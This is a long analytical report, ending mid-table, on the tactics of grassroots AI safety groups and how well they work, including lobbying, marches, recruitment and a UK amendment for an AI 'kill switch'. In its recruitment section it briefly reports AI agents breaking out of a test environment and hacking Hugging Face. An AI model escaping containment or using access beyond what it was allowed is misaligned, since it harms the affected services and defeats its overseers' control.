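# The tactics of grassroots AI safety groups and how well they work

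## The groups, their tools and what counts as success

Grassroots AI safety groups are organisations, run mostly by volunteers, that press governments and companies to slow, halt or regulate the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Most want an international treaty, some want a permanent ban, and one wants juries of ordinary citizens to decide. The groups are small, have little money, and use familiar tactics: letters, lobbying, marches, leaflets, blockades and legal complaints. It is much harder to find out whether these tactics change what lawmakers and companies do than whether the groups carried them out.

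### Who they are

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, Netherlands, in May 2023. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that he took the name from an open letter by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is now PauseAI's largest single funder. Da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the organization has groups in more than 15 countries and has run on under $600,000 since 2023. They expected the money to run out in October 2026, though Fournes has also written that a donation should add two months. PauseAI forbids violence and rejects law-breaking.

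PauseAI US is a separate organisation, led by Holly Elmore in Berkeley, and takes the same position on the law. It is a registered charity that divides its work between building a movement and lobbying. It has also been short of money. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, Elmore (2024) told donors that she had funds only to the end of that year.

PauseAI UK is part of the global PauseAI federation. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run it. The group estimates that about 20 volunteers give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 people turn up fairly reliably when asked. Its protests have drawn larger numbers. In February 2026 it marched through London with other groups, and PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people. In November its protest in London again drew "hundreds", according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand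 pause on advanced AI*.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched Stop AI in 2024 after Elmore, as she told Goldman, "kicked them out" of PauseAI for wanting to break the law. Stop AI describes itself as a "non-violent civil resistance organization", meaning that members will risk arrest but will not hurt anyone. The group removed both founders in 2025. Kirchner disappeared that year after allegedly assaulting a colleague. Five people now lead the group.

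Stop the AI Race is the project of Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, asking the company to halt development if its competitors did the same, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). This is a demand for a conditional pause, a promise to stop training more powerful models if rivals credibly stop too. The group's main events are marches in San Francisco. Nearly 200 people came in March 2026, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*, and "dozens" in September, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). In November about 150 people gathered there, and the group announced rallies in some 20 cities, according to an AFP report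 in enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*.

Pull the Plug is a British group founded at the end of 2025 by Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Organisers told the Guardian, in a report republished by Formosa Deportiva, that the group has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. It calls itself non-violent and advocates direct action, such as interrupting industry dinners. On its *About Us* page, members say they are not anti-AI and ask for government-funded citizens' assemblies whose decisions would bind the government.

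ControlAI is the professional organization among these groups. Its paid staff have briefed more than 300 lawmakers since November 2024, by its own count. They also run web pages that help volunteers find their representatives and write and send them a message. New groups keep forming. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American election.

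Most of these people fear losing control of advanced AI. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be more capable than any one person in every domain, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass all of humanity. Da Rui and Fournes argue that nobody knows how to control such a system, yet each company and country stays in the race because dropping out alone would leave the field to somebody more reckless. This is the reason for demanding a treaty that binds everyone. Trazzi singles out AI that can automate AI research and so improve itself, and StopAI adds mass unemployment to the danger of extinction. Pull the Plug starts from existing harms. Its *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environmental damage of data centres as the complaints behind its national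 march of December 2026, and the demand is regulation.

### The tactics and their price

The table below lists the main tactics. Where an entry names a source, the figure comes from that source. The other time figures are rough estimates.

| Tactic | Who carries it out | Whom it addresses | Volunteer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email through an action tool | Any supporter | The sender's own representatives | Under a minute, by da Rui and Fournes' account of PauseAI's tool |
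| Phone call, personal letter or petition | Any supporter | Lawmakers, sometimes companies | Minutes to an hour |
| Constituent meeting or lobby day | Trained volunteers, ideally from the lawmaker's district | Lawmakers and their staff | Half a day to several days, with training and travel |
| Public comment or testimony | Individuals, some with expertise | Agencies, committees, city councils | A few hours to a few days |
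| March, picket or vigil | Organisers and whoever they can bring | Companies, governments, the press | About four hours for a marcher, on Pull The Plug's December timetable; weeks for organisers |
| Hunger strike | One to three people | Executives and employees | Up to 30 days, as Futurism reported of Reichstadter in 2025 |
| Interruption or blockade | A small team | Executives, and viewers online | An evening plus planning, and possibly time in jail |
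| Leaflets and street stalls | Pairs or small teams | Passers-by | Two or three hours a session |
| Appeals to staff, customers or shareholders | Organisers, with sympathetic insiders | People with influence over a company | Hours to months |
| Regulatory complaint or amicus brief (a written argument from someone outside the case) | Lawyers and trained volunteers | Regulators, courts, attorneys general | Days to weeks of skilled work |

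Behind each row stands somebody who keeps a local group alive. PauseAI US asks its local leaders for five to ten hours a week.

Because these tactics take different amounts of effort, their totals are hard to compare. A tool that lets someone send a message in a minute will produce far more messages than a lobby day will produce meetings, but a thousand emails may still represent less effort, and perhaps less influence, than thirty meetings.

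### From output to outcome

Emails, meetings and marchers are outputs, things that a group itself produces. An outcome is a change in what somebody else does, such as a lawmaker signing a letter, a committee voting or a company changing its policy. The two are easy to confuse. Under "Achievements", PauseAI has listed more than 2,000 members on its chat server, over 100 volunteers, over 40 media appearances and a set of guides to flyering and lobbying, all of which are outputs. They may be necessary, but they don't show that any legislator has acted.

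A group's action leads to a decision in three steps, any of which can fail. The action has to win attention, the attention has to change a belief or an incentive, and that change has to produce the decision.

The people who marched in London in February 2026 wanted the heads of AI companies to back a pause publicly. The BBC and *MIT Technology Review* covered the march, but a news story gives a chief executive no particular reason to agree unless employees, investors or ministers read it and start asking questions.

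Da Rui and Fournes describe a failure at a later step. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk and mostly believes it, but does nothing because acting would use up political capital and none of her voters has ever raised the subject. They say they met a real example in Brussels, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them and asked for more public support. PauseAI's whole case for its own existence is that the people briefing politicians already have the argument and lack only public support for it. The case is plausible, but as they tell it, it rests on one imagined politician and one real one.

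The last step is the decision itself, which may lie with a body that can't deliver what the group ultimately wants. In September 2026 Stop the AI Race urged San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. If they had agreed, that would have been a real and remarkable outcome, but the treaty the organisers want would still have depended on the US and Chinese governments.

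### WUNC

Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly to explain what makes politicians take notice of a crowd. Tilly held that movements impress those in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, or WUNC. Worthiness means respectability, such as sober conduct and credible spokespeople. Unity means that everyone asks for the same thing. Numbers means how many people take part, and commitment means that they are visibly willing to make sacrifices.

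In their view, a clumsy letter does no harm, because lawmakers' offices look at how many people wrote, how consistent their demand was and how much effort they made. Experienced volunteers who visit in person can show that the group deserves to be taken seriously.

However, a tactic that strengthens one of the four qualities can weaken another. One-minute emails raise numbers by lowering the commitment that each message shows. A hunger strike shows enormous commitment but involves very few people. The February march grew because PauseAI joined forces with Pull the Plug, whose members had come for a different demand, so the organisers gained numbers but lost some unity. The turnout is also uncertain, since Pull the Plug estimated 500 and PauseAI 300. Blocking a doorway may show commitment but reduce worthiness, which is roughly why Fournes calls direct action "extremely counterproductive".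 A group can also lose worthiness through someone else's actions. After somebody tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, reporters turned to PauseAI and StopAI because the suspect had posted in their online forums, although both groups condemned the attack and neither had ever counted him as a member.

Tilly's scheme is a good checklist, but its items have no weights, so an organiser can't use it to judge whether 300 marchers are worth more than 30 constituents in a waiting room.

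### Who gets the credit

Even when a lawmaker acts, a tactic's effect is hard to measure, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the tactic (the counterfactual). Nobody observes the counterfactual, and in AI campaigning it is unusually hard even to guess.

If a senator had changed his mind about AI in mid-September 2026, several campaigns could have claimed credit, but the news alone might have persuaded him. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and OpenAI had disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. Protesters outside Downing Street were responding to another Anthropic researcher, who had put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).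 Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco on the 17th, and ControlAI was campaigning for lawmakers' support. Max Blair, one of the San Francisco organisers, acknowledged in KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) that politicians and the companies' own chief executives were already pushing to rein the technology in.

It is also hard to tell what drove PauseAI's recruitment that summer. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and volunteer sign-ups doubled. They then rose to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to the Guardian report in Formosa Deportiva. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that same week. Some recruits may have come because of the protests, and the weekly total doesn't separate them from those who responded to the news. The protests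 also probably got more coverage because of Coxon.

My news-driven reading would be that incidents explain the timing.

PauseAI may deserve more credit for giving worried people a group to join. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement has to exist before a crisis to absorb the people the crisis alarms. The summer's figures are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with the recruits joining some other group if PauseAI had never existed.

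Some of the evidence of success comes from the groups themselves. ControlAI tells visitors that over 100 British lawmakers support its campaign "in part" because of messages from the public. The lawmakers' signatures can be checked, but the claim that the messages helped win them is the group's own judgement. Da Rui and Fournes write that their conference at the European Parliament "led" Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who steered the EU's AI Act, to suggest restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds, though he may already have held that view. They are more careful about an open letter that PauseAI UK sent to Google DeepMind's chief executive after Google withheld a model from the UK's AI Security Institute before release. Sixty policymakers signed the letter, and a couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to its next model. Da Rui and Fournes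 report this sequence without claiming that the letter caused the change, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

### What an experiment can settle

A field experiment avoids much of this problem by randomly choosing who receives the tactic. For example, researchers might pick 100 of 200 legislators at random and have constituents phone those 100 about a bill. Scandals, party pressure and rival campaigns affect both groups equally, apart from chance differences, so any larger difference in votes must come from the calls.

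If 60 of 100 legislators who got calls vote for a bill, and 52 of 100 who got no calls also do, the estimated effect of the calls is 8 percentage points. A campaigner without a comparison group would report 60 supporters. With groups this small, the margin of error runs from about −6 to +22 points, so the calls may have done nothing. Small experiments can also miss real effects, so a null result from one is weak evidence that a tactic fails.

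Randomized experiments can't measure some effects. Researchers can't limit news of a national march to half a country's newspapers, or run a treaty negotiation twice. Legislators also talk to each other, so a call to one may influence another in the comparison group and hide part of the call's effect.

Nearly all the experiments that bear on these tactics come from other issues, and their results may not apply to AI. On a familiar subject, a lawmaker has a record, a party line and a fair idea of what voters think, but ControlAI says most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. A handful of letters could be unusually effective because there is no settled position to change, or useless if the office has no bill to attach them to and a well-funded industry is lobbying the other way. Results for the early steps in the chain probably carry over best, because an office that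 logs calls about a road scheme will log calls about AI. A vote on a state bill is a much poorer guide to whether governments would sign a treaty that each fears its rivals might break.

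## How volunteers are recruited online and what they choose to do

Grassroots AI safety groups recruit heavily online, and the number of people who volunteer depends on the news. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender in London who had never taken direct action, joined Pull the Plug after a summer in which the Hugging Face hack and then Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic increasingly alarmed her. By autumn, according to the Guardian report in Formosa Deportiva, she was filming two fellow members unfurling a banner at a tech industry dinner. PauseAI, the source of most of the available figures, gives newcomers less confrontational work.

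### From a news story to a sign-up

Coxon's resignation post drew more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, and CNN, CBS and Fox News all interviewed him. PauseAI had 681 volunteer sign-ups that week, or about four per million views. The ratio is rough, since one person can view a post many times and some of the 681 will have found PauseAI some other way.

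Far fewer people normally sign up. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes put the number at around 200 applicants a month, or just under 50 a week. That fits the Guardian's report that sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the July hack. The September peak of 681 was therefore about fourteen times the earlier rate, but it covers a single week, and the Guardian describes the rise during the bad news of August and September as fourfold. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian report from Srednja.hr, also gives the 681 figure but credits it to the Guardian, and nobody outside PauseAI seems to have counted the sign-ups.

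A worried person then has to choose a group, which can be difficult. In September 2026 *Open Thread 451*, a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that readers write to their representatives and get involved with PauseAI, but explained that PauseAI and PauseAI US had "split acrimoniously". It suggested that readers outside America join PauseAI, and that Americans ask PauseAI about its plans to expand into the US, join PauseAI US, or try Stop the AI Race. The blogger sided with PauseAI in the dispute, so his advice isn't neutral. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes' post argued that the public will credit or blame both PauseAIs for what either does, whatever their legal status. Holly Elmore's combative posts on X also divide potential supporters. One commenter said they would never give PauseAI US money while she is there, but another found much of what she writes appealing.

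Some campaigns ask people to sign a pledge rather than join a group. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is a pledge page fronted by video creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers between them. Visitors give their name, email address, country and postcode, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The page then links to a list of further actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another nonprofit, has used an assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only if enough people make it. It will hold a march on Washington if 100,000 people sign. Signatories therefore don't risk turning up to find few others there, but the organisers get no march if they fall short.

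### From a chat server to a local group

PauseAI began as a server on Discord, a chat platform. Joep Meindertsma recruited the first members online, and the group held weekly calls. Individual volunteers then started handing out flyers or writing to politicians in their own countries, and volunteers in the more active countries set up their own servers and calls.

Local groups now recruit in a fairly standard way. PauseAI advises organisers to open a chat on WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal and post its invite link on Discord, where moderators add the new group to the website. Organisers list their events on Luma, an events site, and can also use Eventbrite, Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. PauseAI also advises them to end every conversation with a potential recruit by suggesting something the person can do at once, such as coming to a welcome meeting at the library the next evening. The organiser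 should then meet each newcomer individually, ask what they enjoy, and offer them a role in writing to newspapers, contacting other groups, running letter and phone campaigns, or planning events, along with a specific next step.

In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps start these groups. When a potential local leader appears, the volunteer plans a first event with the locals, travels to their city and helps them advertise the event. The new group joins a monthly call with the other groups and reports its figures to the national chapter, which tries to make sure the group could continue if its leader left.

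Discord has let PauseAI grow cheaply, but it has also caused problems. Anyone can join the open server, and the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home had reportedly posted 34 messages there as "Butlerian Jihadist", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Discord also worked badly for making decisions. Until the end of 2025, a leadership team of about twenty people set the direction, and a different subset attended each meeting. PauseAI has since moved its decisions into a shared database, under the rule that anything not written down "does not exist".

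PauseAI UK built a platform called Catalyse so that volunteers can find work without waiting for an organiser to reply. Volunteers can join an existing project or start their own, such as a local event, a piece of research or a lobbying visit. Each project has defined tasks that people claim according to their skills, location and free time, and they log what they have done. PauseAI is considering Catalyse for its other chapters.

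Activoice, PauseAI's tool for emailing politicians, offers an even easier first task. Contacting politicians was much harder for volunteers a few years ago, or even one year ago. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes' post, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalled spending about six hours on a first unsolicited email to a politician. The co-founder's first meeting with a politician's staff went badly and left the volunteer "confused and demoralised". The Australian chapter now shares sample emails, compares the replies, and sends an experienced member to a newcomer's first meeting if the newcomer wants one. Volunteers who find a meeting too daunting can have someone go in their place.

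### How many become active

PauseAI UK's estimates best show how few people do most of the work. At three hours a month each, its 20 or so behind-the-scenes volunteers would supply about 60 hours, less than half of one full-time job. Some surely give much more, so the true total is higher, but an organisation of this size can't staff many projects at once.

Joseph Miller hopes for 10,000 volunteers giving five hours a month, including time at events. About 100 now turn up reliably. He has put the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society at about 20% with his current staff and 50% with a staff of ten. Recruitment would have to stay near its September peak for a long time, and a good share of the recruits would have to keep volunteering.

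None of the groups appears to have published a volunteer retention rate. PauseAI could hardly have calculated one for its early years, because it had no participation figures before its first Activoice campaign in 2026. Da Rui and Fournes say that some chapters and local groups ended when one or two key volunteers got busy or moved away, and they compare the early growth to a random walk.

Turnout at marches is weak evidence that most of the summer's recruits did not become regular marchers. After months of frightening news, Stop the AI Race's November march in San Francisco was slightly smaller than the one it held in March, and attendance at PauseAI's London protest was still in the hundreds. These figures may understate recruits' involvement, because PauseAI's recruits are spread over 17 countries, Stop the AI Race had also announced rallies in other cities, and many volunteers may prefer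 writing emails to marching.

Da Rui and Fournes blame a lack of capacity rather than a lack of interest. They write that newcomers are arriving faster than PauseAI can take them in, although some chapters can cope, and that money for organisers and training would fix this. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, agrees that the groups are badly underfunded, and adds that moving money and turning it into results both take time. These delays are a problem for groups that grow in bursts, because a grant that arrives in December can't pay someone to phone September's recruits while they are still alarmed. Both pieces are appeals for funding, but their explanation fits the little that outsiders can see.

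### What volunteers prefer to do

None of the groups seems to have surveyed its members about which tactics they prefer, so most of the evidence comes from leaders. Meindertsma has said that protests are PauseAI's most visible activity but only a small part of its work, and that "invisible volunteer lobbying" has produced most of its results. He has spent far more time writing to and meeting politicians and journalists than protesting, and he built an email tool and ran workshops so that others could do the same.

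His account of how the time is spent is believable. His claim about results is harder to assess, because outsiders can't check private conversations and he has an interest in correcting PauseAI's image as a protest group. But other leaders have similar priorities. A PauseAI US employee has said the group's top priority is getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts. When Fournes told supporters in September 2026 to drop everything for a few days, he listed contacting journalists and policymakers first, then protesting, then speaking out in public.

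Leaders' priorities may not match what brought the volunteers in. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other concerns about AI. His chapter tries to bring conversations with politicians back to extinction. Other campaigns benefit from local complaints about data centres. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity better known for defending green belt land, told the Guardian that its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000 as it took on data centres. Its supporters study cooling systems and the power grid, and file freedom of information requests. A data centre planned nearby gives people something more specific to investigate than an international treaty does.

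Members also choose groups by tactic. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, reports that Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance before they broke with the group. Some Pull the Plug activists came from the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, where disruption was normal. A survey of PauseAI's members would therefore understate support for blockades among people worried about AI, because those who wanted blockades have joined other groups.

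Groups also differ in how much say a newcomer gets. According to Real Media, the London march in February 2026 ended in a church hall, where dozens of people worked out a strategy for Pull the Plug to promote. PauseAI's chapters run their own activities but must follow a common mission and code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. A recruit with an unusual idea may find Pull the Plug's approach more welcoming, while PauseAI can promise politicians that its demand will stay consistent.

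### Whether small online acts lead to larger ones

The best-known evidence against online activism comes from a study of a Facebook page with about 1.2 million members, the Save Darfur "Cause". *The Structure of Online Activism*, by Kevin Lewis, Kurt Gray and Jens Meierhenrich (2014), examined the page's complete donation and recruitment records. More than 99% of members never donated through the page, and 72% never recruited anyone. The researchers concluded that Facebook had created an illusion of activism.

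The comparison with PauseAI is loose, because joining a Facebook page takes only a click, while applying to volunteer at least signals an intention to do something. The records also missed anything members did elsewhere, such as donating by post or writing to a senator. The result is much more relevant to a pledge page like Team Human's, where a very large number of signatures could come from people who never do anything else.

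*Twitter and Tear Gas* (Tufekci, 2017) raises a different objection, that a movement which gathers a crowd through social media can skip the logistical work that teaches organisers to make decisions together. Organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months on that work. Without it, a movement may be unable to agree on a new tactic or negotiate when circumstances change. PauseAI's old leadership meetings, which different people attended each time, look like an early case of this problem. Its new executive team, written decisions and federation charter are sensible remedies, but they faced their first serious test in September, too recently to judge how well they worked.

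PauseAI's leaders accept much of this criticism. When a commenter worried that AI companies or politicians could capture a mass movement for their own ends, PauseAI replied that it did not want a "blob" of people who occasionally take a small action when prompted. It believes such people show politicians little commitment and drift away when they feel used. Its approach is to give volunteers clearly defined work of their own and train them to train others.

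Some people have climbed this ladder. About 80 volunteers attended PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026. Some of them founded a Belgian chapter within weeks, and the German chapter gained another full-time organiser. But someone who travels to another country for a weekend of training is already committed and might have done these things anyway.

The research that da Rui and Fournes cite to support their own argument suggests that online recruits will be the hardest to keep. Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi, compared applicants who went with applicants who withdrew. Nearly all of them believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organised before. Someone who signs up alone after reading a frightening post believes in the cause but may know no other participants and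 have no organising experience. Damon Centola's work on how behaviour spreads supports the same conclusion. He found that easy actions spread readily between acquaintances, but people usually need encouragement from several trusted contacts before they do something risky or demanding.

McAdam's finding that personal ties matter makes the welcome call and the local group more important than the sign-up page. It also supports telling friends, family and colleagues about one's concerns, the most modest suggestion in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a list of tasks from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. A recruit who arrives with a friend already has such a tie.

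The groups could test this cheaply. PauseAI might randomly give half of its new applicants a personal phone call and the other half an automated email, then count how many in each half were still active three months later. The 681 people who signed up in one September week would have been enough for a useful trial. If a tenth of those who got the email stayed active, a trial of that size would usually detect an improvement of seven or eight percentage points.

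## Lobby days, constituent meetings and briefings of lawmakers

PauseAI US most wants its recruits to meet with the offices of their own representatives. On a lobby day, organisers train a group of volunteers, book meetings with lawmakers or their staff, and give each volunteer a specific request to make. ControlAI does similar work with paid staff, who brief lawmakers one at a time and don't have to be their constituents. The British campaigns have made the most progress, winning signatures, debates and amendments, but not a law.

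### A lobby day in Washington

PauseAI US held a conference called PauseCon in Washington in 2026. Volunteers came from New York, California, Texas, Idaho and Alaska. Felix De Simone, the group's organising director, booked meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty of them. The volunteers also made placards, swapped stories about local organising and protested in front of the Capitol.

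A lobbying workshop prepared volunteers for the meetings. They were to start by asking the member of Congress to support a global treaty halting the development of the most advanced AI, and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. If an office found that too much, they could ask it to back the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Organisers also tailored requests to members' committees. They wanted members who deal with foreign affairs to hold a hearing on extinction risk and a treaty, and senators on the Commerce Committee to get the Evaluation Act, which had stalled there, to a vote.

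The workshop taught volunteers to be polite and professional, although Holly Elmore's own talk called for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy". Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, suggested saying "multilateral agreement" rather than "treaty", because a treaty needs Senate ratification. He also said a staffer had asked him, with contempt, whether he was one of the idiots who wanted China to win. Leahy replied that pausing alone would obviously be foolish and that the United States should negotiate as it had in the Cold War. This apparently made the staffer stop and think.

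One volunteer from New Jersey, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went to five congressional offices in two days. At Representative Robert Menendez's office, a constituent did most of the talking. Nobody was free at Senator Cory Booker's office, so the group took a contact for later. The volunteer then joined a meeting with a member of Senator Andy Kim's staff, met alone with two of Representative Donald Norcross's staff, and went with De Simone to the office of Representative Veronica Escobar of El Paso on behalf of a constituent who couldn't come. Escobar had planned to attend, but because of a vote she only had time to say hello, which was the volunteer's only contact with an elected politician across the four meetings.

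Meeting staff can still be useful, since they advise the member and may stay in touch for years. Alon Torres's *cheat sheet* (2026), a one-page guide for volunteers, recommends accepting a coffee and trying out new arguments on staff, because they are candid about what works. Torres credits the guide's dos and don'ts to more than 140 "congressional briefings", but the advice seems to come from ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, who may not respond like congressional aides. The New Jersey volunteer found staff hard to read because their job includes being friendly and making visitors feel heard, so a pleasant meeting is poor evidence of progress.

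This makes the follow-up important. PauseAI US told volunteers to treat the meetings as a beginning, and one local organiser described contacting his representative's office for weeks until he won it over. Follow-up needs people in the district, and PauseAI US had only about 30 local groups at the time, with a target of about 75 by the end of the year. A week after the conference, the most concrete result the New Jersey volunteer could report was that one office had given two colleagues leads on at least two other offices, which is a small output. The delegation's representatives were also all Democrats, with little influence over Republican-controlled committees.

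A British meeting had a clearer result. PauseAI UK asked its supporters to meet their MPs during a single week and ask them to sign an open letter, which called on the prime minister to make AI companies liable for damage their models cause. It supplied a policy briefing, a draft email, and directions to the right entrance in Parliament. Three constituents from Oxford, one of whom had never written to an MP before, met their MP for forty-five minutes instead of the ten they expected. The MP was sympathetic but had different worries about AI, and made no promise at the meeting but later signed the letter.

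The Oxford request was small enough to grant and easy to check, since an MP has either signed a letter or not. A congressional office, by contrast, can agree that a treaty sounds sensible without committing to anything.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and wrote to every lawmaker in Britain. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, briefed more than 70 between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were in the House of Commons, a similar share were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). She also held eight meetings with staff alone, so in Britain, unlike in Washington, the politicians themselves usually attended. *What We Learned from Briefing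 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that she later doubled her total.

The fullest account of the results is an assessment of the campaign that lgonza and a co-author wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office, and 125 lawmakers had signed its statement. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three of ControlAI's nine to fifteen employees did this work. The assessment gives the time taken as sixteen months, but it is closer to seventeen counting from the start in December 2024.

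About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI and didn't already support it later signed the statement. This figure excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting. If all 160 meetings were with lawmakers who hadn't signed, about 78 would have signed at that rate, so about 45 of the 125 signatories must have signed without a briefing. The assessment attributes five to ten signatures to emails from the public. The rest presumably came from lawmakers who answered ControlAI's own messages or heard about the statement from colleagues.

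The 48.5% is impressive for a subject that many of these politicians had never heard of, but it covers only those who accepted a meeting, about a tenth of the more than 1,500 members of Westminster and the devolved legislatures. They were probably more curious or more worried about AI than those who ignored the invitation, so briefings wouldn't necessarily win over half of Parliament.

The statement they signed begins by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, but the statement doesn't mention a prohibition. A Labour MP could sign it without asking the Labour government for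 anything it hadn't already promised.

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, writes that the coalition of signatories led to them. That is plausible, since signatories can ask for a debate, but a Lords debate doesn't bind the government.

ControlAI has used the same method abroad. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary committees held several hearings on superintelligence, at which Miotti and Leahy testified. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period, so professionals, too, mostly meet staff in Washington. The Canadian hearings are a more substantial outcome than signatures, because a committee has to set aside time for them, but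 the only evidence that the briefings led to them is ControlAI's own account.

ControlAI argues that each success makes the next one easier. Its staff began in Britain with no supporters to point to, but they could tell Canadians that dozens of British lawmakers already recognised the danger. The Canadian figures fit this argument. One person there met about eleven lawmakers a month, roughly the same pace as in García Martínez's first six months in Britain, when two people led most briefings. But by then ControlAI had also improved its materials, and AI was in the news more often.

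British signatures haven't accelerated in the same way. ControlAI had just over 110 by the end of January 2026, an average of about eight a month, and then gained at most fifteen in the three months to early May. Its staff may have moved on to legislation, or the most willing lawmakers may have already signed.

### The kill switch amendment

The campaign's most ambitious result was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules for protecting essential computer systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted it with the organisation's input and tabled it on 18 March 2026 as new clause 12 (NC12). Eleven MPs co-sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

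NC12 would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and operators could have gone to the High Court.

Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that the switch would cover both AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. He also said that the government could use it if there was sufficient evidence that things *would* go wrong, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). His clause, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), was narrower. It defines an emergency as one in which an AI system has already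 helped to compromise an important network and is available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A dangerous model still in training, ControlAI's greatest fear, would apparently not have qualified. The clause mentions superintelligence only in a separate duty on ministers to report every six months on possible causes of emergencies.

Parliament ran out of time for the bill before the session ended in April, and the government carried it over to the next one, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June along with dozens of other proposals, and Sobel spoke in the debate. MPs then voted on three other amendments and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 never came to a vote, and the bill passed the Commons without it.

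Parliamentarians raised the subject again in a debate on 14 July, complaining that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it", as Howse (2026) reported in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones also tabled an amendment in the Lords to find out whether the bill's rules for digital services cover generative AI, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. ControlAI lists Clement-Jones among its supporters, but nothing shows that it was involved in his amendment, which is also much more modest than a kill switch.

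NC12 shows that briefings can produce more than signatures. An MP put his name to detailed legislation, and MPs from three parties and one independent joined him. lgonza and the co-author call it the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. But tabling an amendment is easy for a backbencher, and the government's position didn't visibly change.

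### The comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, the same assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The table gives its figures.

| Campaign | Support won | Time | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, AI regulation | 125 lawmakers signed a statement | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers backed the bill | About 5.5 years | 1–2 |
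| People's Pledge, referendum on the EU | 87 MPs signed | About 12 months | 3–5 |
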